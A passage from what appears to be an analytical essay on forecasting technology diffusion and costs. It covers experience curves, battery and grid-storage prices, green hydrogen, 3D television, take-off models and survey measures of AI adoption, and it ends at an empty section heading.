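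Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because the output of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a proportional steady rate, which is Moore's law. Their forecasts would diverge once growth slowed, as it must on an S-curve. For example, if the world added a steady 600 GW a year to its roughly 2,900 GW of solar capacity, the total would double in about five years, but the next doubling would take about ten. Wright's law implies that costs would then fall more and more slowly, while Moore's law implies that they would keep falling at the same rate. Hindcasts on technologies that are still growing exponentially can't show which law is right.

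Later work turned these laws into ranges of outcomes. *How predictable is technological progress?* treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster has estimated the average change from m annual changes. The variance of the forecast error h years ahead is then:

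K²·(h + h²/m)

In the variance of a forecast h years ahead, the h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from error in the trend estimated from m years of data. For solar panels, K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks to log cost, is about 0.15. One standard deviation of error in a ten-year cost forecast is then a factor of 1.7 with 40 years of data and a factor of 2.3 with five. In hindcasts of 53 technologies, the errors matched the theory reasonably well once the researchers allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year, which widens the forecast range.

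In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law the same way on 51 technologies, using six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors were again about as large as the theory implied, which is good evidence for the forecast ranges. But Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though its hindcasts used the true future output.

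Learning rates varied widely, from about 5% for wind turbines to 23% for solar panels and 45% for transistors. The sample included only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. It left out technologies such as coal, whose price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and American nuclear power, whose cost rose two- or threefold. The hindcasts therefore show how predictable a cost decline is once it has begun, but not whether a new technology will have one.

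### How an error in output becomes an error in cost

Forecasters don't know future output, so a wrong diffusion forecast leads to a wrong cost forecast. If annual solar additions had stayed at their 2015 level, world capacity would have grown 3.2-fold by 2025 instead of 12.7-fold. Using capacity as a rough measure of cumulative production, the learning rate that Lafond and colleagues estimated implies that panel costs would fall 36% with 3.2-fold growth and 62% with 12.7-fold growth. A forecaster who had the right experience curve but assumed constant additions would have forecast a cost about two-thirds too high. An energy model that selected technologies by cost would then have projected too little solar power, which would have made the original mistake look reasonable.

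Way and colleagues dealt with this by calculating costs separately for each assumed growth path. A recent study of space launches, *From Sputnik to Starship*, also uses several growth rates. In its central scenario, the payload sent into orbit grows by 13.3% a year and the cost of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040. At that growth rate, the cumulative payload doubles fewer than three times by 2040, so the cost would have to fall by about 60% per doubling. This decline is far steeper than that of solar panels, and it makes the forecast very sensitive to the assumed growth rate.

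### Battery prices since 2010

BloombergNEF has surveyed the price of lithium-ion battery packs every year since 2010. According to McKerracher, its head of clean transport, the average fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year. The price rose in 2022 but then fell again. Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives averages of $139 for 2023 and $115 for 2024.

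In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that battery pack prices would fall a further 3% in 2026, to $105 per kilowatt-hour (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025). Instead they rose 5% to $117 (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The new survey puts the 2025 price at $111 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026), probably because it adjusts for inflation. A 3% fall from $111 would have brought the price to about $108, so the forecast was 8% too low. Extending the average decline since 2010 would have given about $93, 20% too low.

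Two rises in sixteen years do not show that the trend has ended. If battery prices fell by 16% a year on average and were as volatile as solar panel prices, the random-walk model would produce a rise in about one year out of eight.

The causes in 2026 differed by region. Kothari reports that tariffs and more local production raised average prices by 16% in North America, to $145. In Europe, competition and better access to Chinese batteries cut them by 4%, to $130. Prices in China rose 2% to $88, partly because of a new tax on batteries and smaller tax rebates for exporters. TMTPost's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%* adds that demand for grid storage was higher than expected, some cells were in short supply and raw materials cost more. Prices rose 23% for stationary storage packs but only 2% for electric vehicle packs. More demand should lower prices in the long run as manufacturers gain experience, but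 it can raise them in the short run because new factories and mines take time to build.

The fall in 2025 also had causes other than experience. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes it to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. LFP packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $128 for packs that use nickel, manganese and cobalt. If LFP's share of a market made up of these two types rose from 40% to 60%, the average price would fall by about 9% without either type getting cheaper. An experience curve fitted to average prices includes all these effects in its learning rate.

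### Long-range projections that were too high

In *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios for the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries. They concluded that most projections were too high, especially for large solar plants and batteries. The table compares the review's figures for four-hour grid batteries with two other estimates of actual costs.

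| Grid battery cost | Dollars per kWh |
|---|---|
| Projections for 2030 | 125–180 |
| Projections for 2050 | 75–115 (almost 200 for the US) |
| Actual, according to the review | About 100 |
| Actual in 2025, BloombergNEF | 117 |
| Actual in 2025, International Renewable Energy Agency | About 140 |

The BloombergNEF figure comes from Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*, and the last figure comes from Balkan Green Energy News. Estimates differ partly because a complete system includes much more than the battery pack. Some projections also include permits and land, while the review takes past battery prices from a BloombergNEF survey of packs.

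All three estimates support the conclusion that projections for 2030 were too high, since costs had reached or passed the projected range about five years early. The review also suggests that costs had already reached the level projected for 2050, or would within a couple of years. This is less certain for batteries, because both estimates for 2025 are above the main 2050 range.

*The future arrived early*, a pv magazine article that shares some authors with the review, attributes the errors to forecasts of output. It argues that learning rates for solar power and batteries have been fairly stable, but that forecasters assumed too few doublings of cumulative output. The review also attributes the errors to outdated cost data and the choice of learning rates. One of the highest battery projections, from the IEA, applied an average learning rate of 16% to costs from 2015. At that rate, the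 fall in pack prices since 2010 would have taken 15 doublings, or a 30,000-fold increase in cumulative output. Such an increase is hard to believe for a product that was already in phones and laptops, so the learning rate was probably too low as well.

Cost forecasts for rooftop solar have instead been too low. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues find that its electricity cost more on average than even the highest projections, which reached about 19 cents per kWh for 2024. A 2013 forecast by Nagy and colleagues, based on Moore's law, now looks much too optimistic. It put the cost for home systems at 6 cents per kWh in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents.

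### Grid storage

Forecasts of battery installations have been too low even over very short periods. In October 2025, BloombergNEF expected the world to install 92 GW (247 GWh) of grid storage that year. The world installed 112 GW (307 GWh), according to *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026). The forecast was about a fifth too low with less than three months of the year left. The error may have been larger, because the 45% growth in the headline implies that BloombergNEF has since raised its 2025 figure to about 130 GW.

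During 2026, BloombergNEF raised its storage forecast for the year from 158 GW to 188 GW. About 5 GW of the increase came from counting storage at American data centres for the first time. The forecast rose by the other roughly 25 GW even though storage packs became 23% more expensive that year, so price alone would have been a poor guide to sales.

In the longer forecast, growth in annual additions slows after 2027. BloombergNEF expects 209 GW of additions in 2027 and a total of 3,098 GW by 2036. Ignoring retirements, that implies an average of about 266 GW a year from 2028 to 2036, only 27% more than in 2027. This resembles the solar outlooks that proved too low, but a slowdown is plausible for storage. Battery owners earn money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and each new battery narrows that price gap.

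### When cheaper batteries are not enough

Falling battery prices do not remove the other obstacles to building storage. In 2025, a storage pack cost $70 per kWh and a complete system cost $117 per kWh, so making packs 20% cheaper would cut the cost of the system by only 12% if nothing else changed. The costs of construction, permits and grid connections need not follow the battery's experience curve. In the United States, high labour and sales costs have kept rooftop solar expensive even as panels have become cheap. A lower battery price also does not shorten the wait for a grid connection, which can take years.

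Rules can also keep a low world price from reaching buyers. An average pack costs 65% more in North America than in China, largely because of trade policy and local production costs. Rules can create demand too. China used to require many new wind and solar farms to include batteries, but has now dropped that requirement. *China's half-year energy storage deployments post first-ever decline to 22GW/59GWh* (Xiao, 2026) reports the country's first fall in half-yearly installations. The rule change is a plausible cause, but developers had also rushed to finish solar and wind projects in the first half of 2025, which probably raised the 2025 figure used for comparison.

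Material shortages can interrupt the feedback between sales and price. If battery production grows faster than lithium mining, lithium becomes more expensive, and the increase can outweigh savings in manufacturing. High prices then encourage new mines and other battery chemistries, so a shortage is more likely to delay the spread of batteries than to limit it permanently. BloombergNEF expects pack prices to fall again in 2027.

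Buyers' habits matter more as battery prices fall. A 60 kWh car battery would have cost about $88,000 at the average pack price in 2010, but costs about $6,200 at the 2026 price for electric vehicles. Halving the price again would save only about $3,100. The earlier fall made electric cars affordable to ordinary drivers, but a further halving may do little to persuade someone who has nowhere to charge or prefers a familiar car. Every halving looks the same on an experience curve, but a forecaster who assumes each one will bring in as many buyers as the last is likely to overestimate sales.

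## Take-off: technologies that were expected to spread and did not

Forecasters cannot use an S-curve to predict whether a new technology will take off. In the logistic equation with a positive k, y grows whenever it is between zero and L, and the Bass and Gompertz models also allow only growth. Anyone who fits one of these curves to a product's first sales therefore assumes that the product will succeed. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes Gompertz and Fisher-Pry curves as ways to predict when a product is nearing maturity. That is a sensible use, but many new products never approach maturity.

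### What a database of completed curves leaves out

Pooling many past technologies does not help with this problem if all of them succeeded, like the 120 in Wagenvoort's database. The original data covered 339 technologies, of which 49 were excluded for having too few observations, another 74 for not being close to the ceiling, and 61 more for lacking early data. Some of these were young technologies that were still growing, but the same requirements also exclude a product that sells poorly for five years and then disappears. Wagenvoort adds that the database's sources already favoured successful technologies.

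The database excludes carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and buries it, because the technology had fewer than 15 worldwide observations and showed no sign of levelling off. The database therefore can't show how often technologies at that stage go on to spread widely.

Leaving out failures makes forecasts look more reliable than they are. If p is the chance that a technology takes off, the chance that it ends up above some high level x is:

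P(above x) = p · P(above x, given take-off)

Suppose 60% of technologies take off, and a forecaster's 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated for those that do. If the failures all end up below their intervals, the intervals contain the outcome only 54% of the time, and the chance of exceeding the median forecast is 30%, not 50%. Testing on completed S-curves would not reveal this, because every technology in the test data took off.

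The bias should matter less for a technology that has clearly taken off. But a product that appears to be at 5% of its ceiling may already be near its peak.

The database also omits declines after the peak, such as the fall in world production of the insecticide DDT. This is reasonable in a study of how technologies grow, but it means a hindcast can count as accurate even if the technology later collapsed.

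### When household products take off

Marketing researchers had often used sales data only from take-off onwards, but Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, looked at the years before it. They found that sales of new kinds of household products typically stayed low and then jumped, by more than 400% on average. Managers usually expected sales to grow in a straight line, and many did not know that successful products had a distinct take-off.

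Golder and Tellis define take-off as the first year in which a product's percentage sales growth crosses a threshold, which is lower for products with higher sales. A fixed threshold would work poorly because sales can double from a tiny base before a product has taken off. Their rule correctly identified the take-off in more than 90% of their product categories.

Sixteen product categories introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch, compared with 18 years for categories introduced before the war. At take-off, the postwar categories had an average market penetration of only 1.7%, and their prices had fallen to an average of 63% of the launch price. Many products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100.

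Golder and Tellis predicted take-off with a hazard model, which estimates the chance of an event in each period if it has not happened yet. The lecture notes *Take-off Disruption* give its form:

h(t) = h0(t)·exp(β·z(t))

Here h is a product's chance of taking off in year t, h0 is the baseline chance, z is a characteristic such as price, and β is the strength of its effect. For example, if z were the logarithm of price and β were −2, halving the price would quadruple the chance of take-off that year. The model uses the same β for every category, so it treats price as equally important for all kinds of products.

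Price and penetration were both strongly associated with take-off. The model could predict the year of take-off with an expected average error of 1.9 years at launch, and 1.2 years with data up to a year before take-off.

This is impressive for a product with no sales history, but it does not show that cutting the price causes take-off. Prices also fall because sales rise, as Golder and Tellis acknowledge. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) argues instead that sales start low because the first versions of a product are primitive, and take off when new companies enter the market and improve it. Falling prices may accompany take-off without being its main cause.

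A more serious limitation for forecasters is that an average time to take-off includes only products that took off. Someone launching a new appliance can use the six-year average to plan for a slow start, but it is little help in estimating the risk that sales will never rise.

### 3D television

3D television shows that a product can take off, by most measures of sales, and still fail. 3D sets went on general sale in 2010, soon after *Avatar* made 3D popular in cinemas. In January, the market research firm DisplaySearch forecast that 3D sets would take off that year and reach annual sales of 64 million in 2018, as Widescreen Review's *3D Display Revenues Forecast To Reach $22B By 2018* (2010) reports. DisplaySearch then published three more forecasts within ten months.

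| Published in 2010 | Sets expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 64 million in 2018 | The last two major manufacturers stopped in 2017 |
| April | 27 million in 2013 | 45 million |
| July | 43 million in 2014 | 45 million a year earlier |
| October | Over 90 million in 2014 | 45 million in 2013, up only 8% on 2012 |

The April forecast, from Digital TV News' *DisplaySearch Upgrades 3D-Capable TV Shipment Forecast* (2010), was 40% too low. In 2013 it would have seemed too cautious, although 3D television was about to fail. According to Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014), shipments rose from 2.3 million in 2010 to 41.5 million in 2012 and 45.0 million in 2013, when one in five flat-panel televisions had 3D.

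A logistic curve through those three figures has a ceiling of about 45 million sets a year. It would have correctly predicted that growth was ending, and it would have predicted 2014 sales far better than the October forecast did. But it would also have wrongly predicted that sales would stay at about 45 million.

In the United States, 3D sets fell from 23% of spending on televisions in 2012 to 8% in 2016, according to CNET's *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead* (2017). LG and Sony then dropped 3D. An LG manager said 3D was not a major reason for choosing a television and that few owners seemed to use it much.

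Sales of 3D televisions were a poor measure of demand for 3D because many expensive sets had it built in. At the time, sales of 3D glasses gave better evidence. Widescreen Review's *3D TV Not Growing As Fast As TV Makers Expected In 2010* (2010) reports that shops in most of Western Europe were selling fewer than one pair per 3D set. A DisplaySearch analyst considered two pairs healthy and worried that some buyers couldn't find a premium set without 3D.

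Yet the same October report more than doubled DisplaySearch's July forecast for 2014, which appears in Digital TV News' *3D TV Shipments Expected to Reach 3.4M in 2010* (2010). DisplaySearch raised the figure because prices were falling and manufacturers planned new models. Those were good reasons to expect more 3D sets in shops, but not to expect people to watch them in 3D. A forecast of glasses sold or hours watched would have been harder to make but much more informative.

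### Green hydrogen

Green hydrogen comes from electrolysers, machines that use renewable electricity to split water. It could replace fossil fuels in industries that are hard to run on electricity directly, such as steelmaking and shipping. Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, forecast the growth of electrolyser capacity with a logistic curve whose ceiling moves:

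C(t+1) = C(t) + b·C(t)·(1 − C(t)/M(t))

C is capacity, M is the maximum capacity that policy and demand would support, and b is the annual growth rate while C is far below M. They based M on announced projects, import plans and climate scenarios, and it rose from 254 GW in 2030 to 3,600 GW in 2050. They then ran 10,000 simulations with different starting capacities and growth rates.

Odenweller and colleagues had almost no history from which to estimate b, so they used the growth of wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, which averaged 39% a year, and ruled out anything below 15%. The model therefore assumed that electrolysers would take off, and a similar assumption is built into the 120-technology database. They acknowledged this, calling their probabilities conditional on continued policy support. They also warned that hydrogen needs supply, customers and pipelines to grow together,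 whereas wind and solar power could feed into an existing grid.

The forecast's starting point was too high. Its estimate for 2023 was based on the assumption that developers would finish everything already under construction and, on average, 30% of the projects at the feasibility stage. That gave an expected capacity of 3.5 GW and a minimum of 1.02 GW. Actual capacity was about 0.92 GW, below the lowest value the model allowed.

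The main conclusion still holds up well. The paper predicted that green hydrogen would remain scarce into the 2030s and that the European Union could not reach its target of 6 GW of electrolysers by 2024. At the end of that year, the world had only about 2 GW.

Capacity doubled in 2025 to just over 4 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), so it has roughly doubled each year since 2023 from a very small base. That is faster than the model's 39% a year, but the model's path starts from 3.5 GW in 2023 and reaches 6.7 GW by 2025. Actual capacity in 2025 was about 40% lower, roughly a year and a half behind that path. The model has so far been wrong about timing, and it is too early to say whether it was wrong about take-off.

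### Announced and completed projects

Developers' announcements were much less accurate than the model. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 projects due to start in 2023. In 2021, developers planned to add 4.3 GW in 2023. By 2022 the figure had fallen to 2.6 GW, and by 2023 to 1.0 GW. They completed 0.3 GW, or 7% of the original total.

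The 7% figure overstates how reliable the early announcements were. Almost none of the projects announced by 2021 opened on time, and most of the capacity completed in 2023 came from projects announced later. Of the capacity announced by 2021, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the records. Even among projects that had a firm investment decision in 2022 or were already under construction, only 8% of the capacity due in 2023 was completed on schedule.

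Ueckerdt reports in *Hydrogen project evaluation* that developers did no better the next year, when they completed on time 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW announced a year earlier, or 4%. Meanwhile, the capacity announced for 2030 rose from 161 GW to 422 GW between 2021 and 2023, although 97% of it was still at the concept or feasibility stage.

The pandemic, high electricity prices in Europe and rising interest rates all hurt projects in these years. Odenweller and Ueckerdt also point to problems specific to hydrogen. Electrolysers became more expensive, few customers signed contracts to buy hydrogen, and support policies arrived late. The lack of customers has persisted. The IEA found that only about a fifth of the volume in new purchase agreements in 2025 was backed by firm contracts. It also found that clean hydrogen would still cost more than hydrogen from fossil fuels in most of the world in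 the near term.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that carbon capture projects have had similarly high failure rates, while solar and wind projects have not. A likely reason is that factories can mass-produce solar panels, but engineers have to design much of a carbon capture plant for its site. Hydrogen falls in between, because factories can mass-produce the core of an electrolyser but not the plant around it. The growth rates of wind and solar power are therefore a weaker basis for forecasting hydrogen. A forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have given some weight to carbon capture as well, which would have lowered the forecast and widened its range.

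Estimates of capacity in 2030 still vary widely. Argus Media reports an IEA estimate that projects with firm investment decisions would bring capacity to 26 GW, and that adding other likely projects would bring it to about 65 GW, similar to the early growth of solar and offshore wind. Capacity was 4 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow about 45% a year to reach the first total and 75% a year to reach the second. Building everything in the 422 GW pipeline would require growth of about 150% a year. The IEA has since lowered its estimate of how much clean hydrogen committed and likely projects will produce in 2030, from 10 million tonnes to just over 6 million. These projects include some that use fossil fuels with carbon capture.

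### Never, or not yet

When a deadline passes and a technology has not spread, the forecast was wrong, but it may be unclear whether the technology is late or has failed. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep investing. A long delay is evidence of failure, and its strength depends on how long successful technologies usually take:

P(eventual take-off) = p·S(t) / (p·S(t) + 1 − p)

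Here p is the chance of take-off at launch, and S(t) is the share of eventual successes that have not taken off after t years. Suppose p is 50% and successes take off at random times, six years after launch on average, like Golder and Tellis's post-war products. The chance of eventual success falls to 27% after six years without take-off and to 12% after twelve. If the average wait is 18 years, as for the pre-war products, the chance after twelve years is still 34%. A forecaster who compares hydrogen plants with kitchen appliances will therefore give up on the plants much sooner than one who compares them with slower technologies.

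The hardest number to find is p. Broad reviews of old predictions give a rough idea of it, because they include predictions that failed. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Even the latest predictions had had more than 30 years to come true, so most of the failures were probably wrong about whether something would happen, not when. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so general scepticism would not have helped much.

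In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright, in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate the forecasts, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. That is a low success rate for forecasts described as very likely, although some of the failures may only have been late.

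In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference. They also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, but this comparison can include only events that happened. It leaves out predictions of things that never happened, all of which were too optimistic.

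Both of the later reviews found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. In one, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The other, by Fye and colleagues, found the same pattern for computers and robots, but its data did not explain why. One plausible reason is that computer chips kept getting cheaper and faster for decades, so many forecasts needed only that trend to continue. But 3D television, also an electronic product, did not catch on even though its price was falling and every major manufacturer backed it.

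## AI adoption: which quantity is following a curve?

Recent estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they measure different things. Adoption can mean that a person has tried a chatbot once or uses one at work every day, or that a company uses AI to draft a few emails or to run most of its operations. Each of these measures has its own ceiling and growth rate, so a forecaster has to choose one before fitting a curve.

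### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau has the most useful record for forecasters. Every two weeks it sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each business counts equally, regardless of its size.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this survey, which gave 18%, with two others from the end of 2025. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming asked workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs, and the result was 41%. The Atlanta Fed asked senior managers whether their firms use AI, and the result was 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Atlanta Fed weights each answer by the firm's number of employees, so if a manager at a large company says it uses AI somewhere, its whole workforce counts toward the 78%.

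Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies, tracks how many of its customers pay for an AI product each month. The consultancy McKinsey asks people in 97 countries whether their organizations regularly use AI in at least one function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the latest results for both.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test for the largest listed American companies. A language model scored the passages about AI in each company's annual report from 1 to 5. The table below counts only companies with a 4 or 5 as adopters. These companies had put AI into full use and expected financial results from it, or had built it deeply into the business.

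| What counts as adoption | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Household used AI in the past two months (US adults) | 57% | June 2025 |
| Uses generative AI for work (US workers) | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Used AI in any function in the past two weeks (US businesses) | 24.6% | Late September to early October 2026 |
| The same, for businesses with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
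| Paid for an AI product that month (Ramp customers) | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Organization regularly uses AI (McKinsey respondents) | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 |
| AI in full use or deeply built in (S&P 500 companies) | 21% | 2025 |

The household figure comes from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The two Census figures for businesses come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

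The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses" that pay for AI, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. Those customers are probably keener on new technology than most firms, since the Census figure is less than half as high.

The measured adoption rate depends as much on the threshold as on the sample. By the strict test, only 8% of the banks in the S&P 500 had adopted AI in 2025. Another 85% were at the pilot stage, using AI in particular products or processes without emphasizing any financial effect. If pilots counted, bank adoption would be 92%.

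### How much of the work

None of the figures in the table shows how much work people do with AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of American firms, with 32% of all employees, used AI around the end of 2025. But they also found that 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

Managers also use AI only lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

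Griliches found the same gap with hybrid corn, which most farmers first tried on only part of their land. For AI, a simple way to express it is:

W = A·D

W is the share of all work done with AI, A is the share of work that takes place in firms that use AI, and D is the share of those firms' work that is done with AI. W is the product of A and D, so its proportional growth rate is approximately the sum of theirs. If A doubles from 40% to 80% while D triples from 4% to 12%, W rises sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. A curve fitted to the number of adopters would then show a market close to saturation, even though more than 90% of all work was still done without AI.

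### How a change of wording looks like growth

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which includes work such as accounting and marketing. The last survey in October, with the old wording, gave 10%, and a survey in the first half of November, with the new wording, gave 17.3%. At the earlier pace, that rise would have taken more than a year. A forecaster who joined the two series would wrongly conclude that AI use had surged.

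AI use at the largest companies also appeared to peak in the old series. A chart published by the investment firm Apollo in September 2025 showed it falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Someone fitting an S-curve could have taken this as a sign that adoption was levelling off. Willison shows that under the new wording, the share for companies of this size rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the wording changed, but adoption was clearly still growing.

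On 19 October 2026, after an executive order from President Trump, the Bureau changed the wording again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they use it has risen to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name is the cause. If the share answering yes is still about 25%, the true share could be from 25% to 39%, a range wider than all the growth since November 2025.

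### What firms expected and what they did

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Their answers are among the few forecasts of AI adoption that can be compared with what happened.

| Forecast made | Expected share | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 6.6% | About 6% in October 2024 |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | In line with this by the end of June |
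| October 2025 | 14% | No comparable figure, because the wording changed |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | Just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Late April 2026 | 23.0% | 24.6% by early October |

The first forecast appears in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), and the second in a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Yu and colleagues report the forecasts from October 2025 and April 2026.

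Simple rules would have done nearly as well as these forecasts. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI. A forecast of no change would have been about 0.6 percentage points too low, and the firms' own forecast was about 0.6 points too high. In April 2026, 19.8% of firms used AI, up from 17.3% in November. The same percentage increase again would give 22.7% in October, close to the firms' forecast of 23.0%.

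Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares firms' expectations of AI use with later use from 2023 to 2026. At first, AI spread more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected pace. A summary of the paper, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. A 2-point error is proportionally much larger when 5% of firms use AI than when 25% do.

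According to TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share of firms using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. The forecast may have been closer than that, because the two-weekly figures rose from 3.7% to 5.4% between September 2023 and February 2024, which is growth of about 46% over nearly the same months.

Firms' answers about their expected use of AI showed an acceleration about six months early, which a curve fitted to past use could not have done. The think tank EIG noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025.

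Firms were much worse at predicting what AI would do to their workforces. In early 2024, about 5% of surveyed firms said AI had changed their number of employees, and nearly 12% expected it to do so soon. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that two years later, 2.3% said AI had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it, for a slightly lower total of 4.3%. Many more firms were using AI by then, so even when a forecast of adoption is about right, a forecast of its effects can be far off.

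Some forecasts cannot be checked yet. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Growth rates from 0.13 to 2.1

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, used logistic curves to project how fast AI agents will spread in five American metropolitan areas. Agents are AI systems that receive a goal and carry out the steps themselves. Gupta and Kumar had no long record of agent use, so they looked for a plausible growth rate k in other data.

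They measured time in calendar years, so k is a rate per year. Their highest value confirms this, since it comes from a projected eightfold rise in one year, and the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1. Dividing 4.4 by k gives the takeover time in years. The table adds two rough estimates calculated from the Census and S&P 500 figures, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| What the growth rate describes | k per year | Takeover time |
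|---|---|---|
| AI's share of job postings, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 34 years |
| Companies using any kind of AI, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 years |
| Agents in New York, assumed | 0.48 | 9 years |
| Businesses using AI, Census, old wording, 2023–2025 | About 0.53 | 8 years |
| S&P 500 companies with AI in full use, 2022–2025 | About 0.54 | 8 years |
| Agents in the San Francisco Bay Area, assumed | 0.85 | 5 years |
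| Business software that includes agents, projected for 2026 | 2.1 | 2 years |

Neither fitted curve is a good guide. The curve for companies relies on nine yearly McKinsey figures and explains 70% of the variation. The curve for job postings explains only 39% and badly underestimates recent growth. AI's share of postings rose 78% in eleven months, from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026, while a logistic curve with k = 0.13 never grows by more than 14% a year.

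Gupta and Kumar argue that agents should spread faster than AI in general, so they treat 0.25 as a lower bound. Their upper bound comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will be in 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast covers what software companies put in their products, not whether their customers use it. The value of 0.85 lies between the two bounds, but values in that range imply takeover times from 2 to 18 years.

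The choice of k has a large effect on Gupta and Kumar's results. They scored 236 occupations on how much of the work AI agents could take over and how widely employers would be using the agents. With k = 0.85, 71% of the occupations pass the threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco area by 2027. The figure is 87% with k = 1.20 and 2.5% with k = 0.40. They say this range includes the value of k fitted to job postings, but its lower end, 0.40, is three times that value. Either of the fitted values would give 2.5% or less.

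Gupta and Kumar also mixed two quantities when they dated the inflection point. In mid-2025, 62% of companies in McKinsey's survey were at least experimenting with agents. They inferred from this that the world was already past the steepest part of the curve, probably by a year or two. But only 23% of the companies were expanding their use of agents. If that share is the better measure of adoption, the San Francisco growth rate and ceiling put the inflection point in late 2026.

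The Census and S&P 500 estimates agree closely, even though the first counts any use in making goods or services and the second counts only full-scale use. Their agreement is weak evidence that adoption has a natural speed, because both estimates depend on the assumed ceiling. The more recent Census figures, from November 2025 to early October 2026, give k = 0.50 with a ceiling of 100% and k = 0.84 with a ceiling of 40%. A year later, the two curves are close together, at 35% and 31% of businesses, but by the end of 2030 they are at 74% and 39%.

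### Decades or years?

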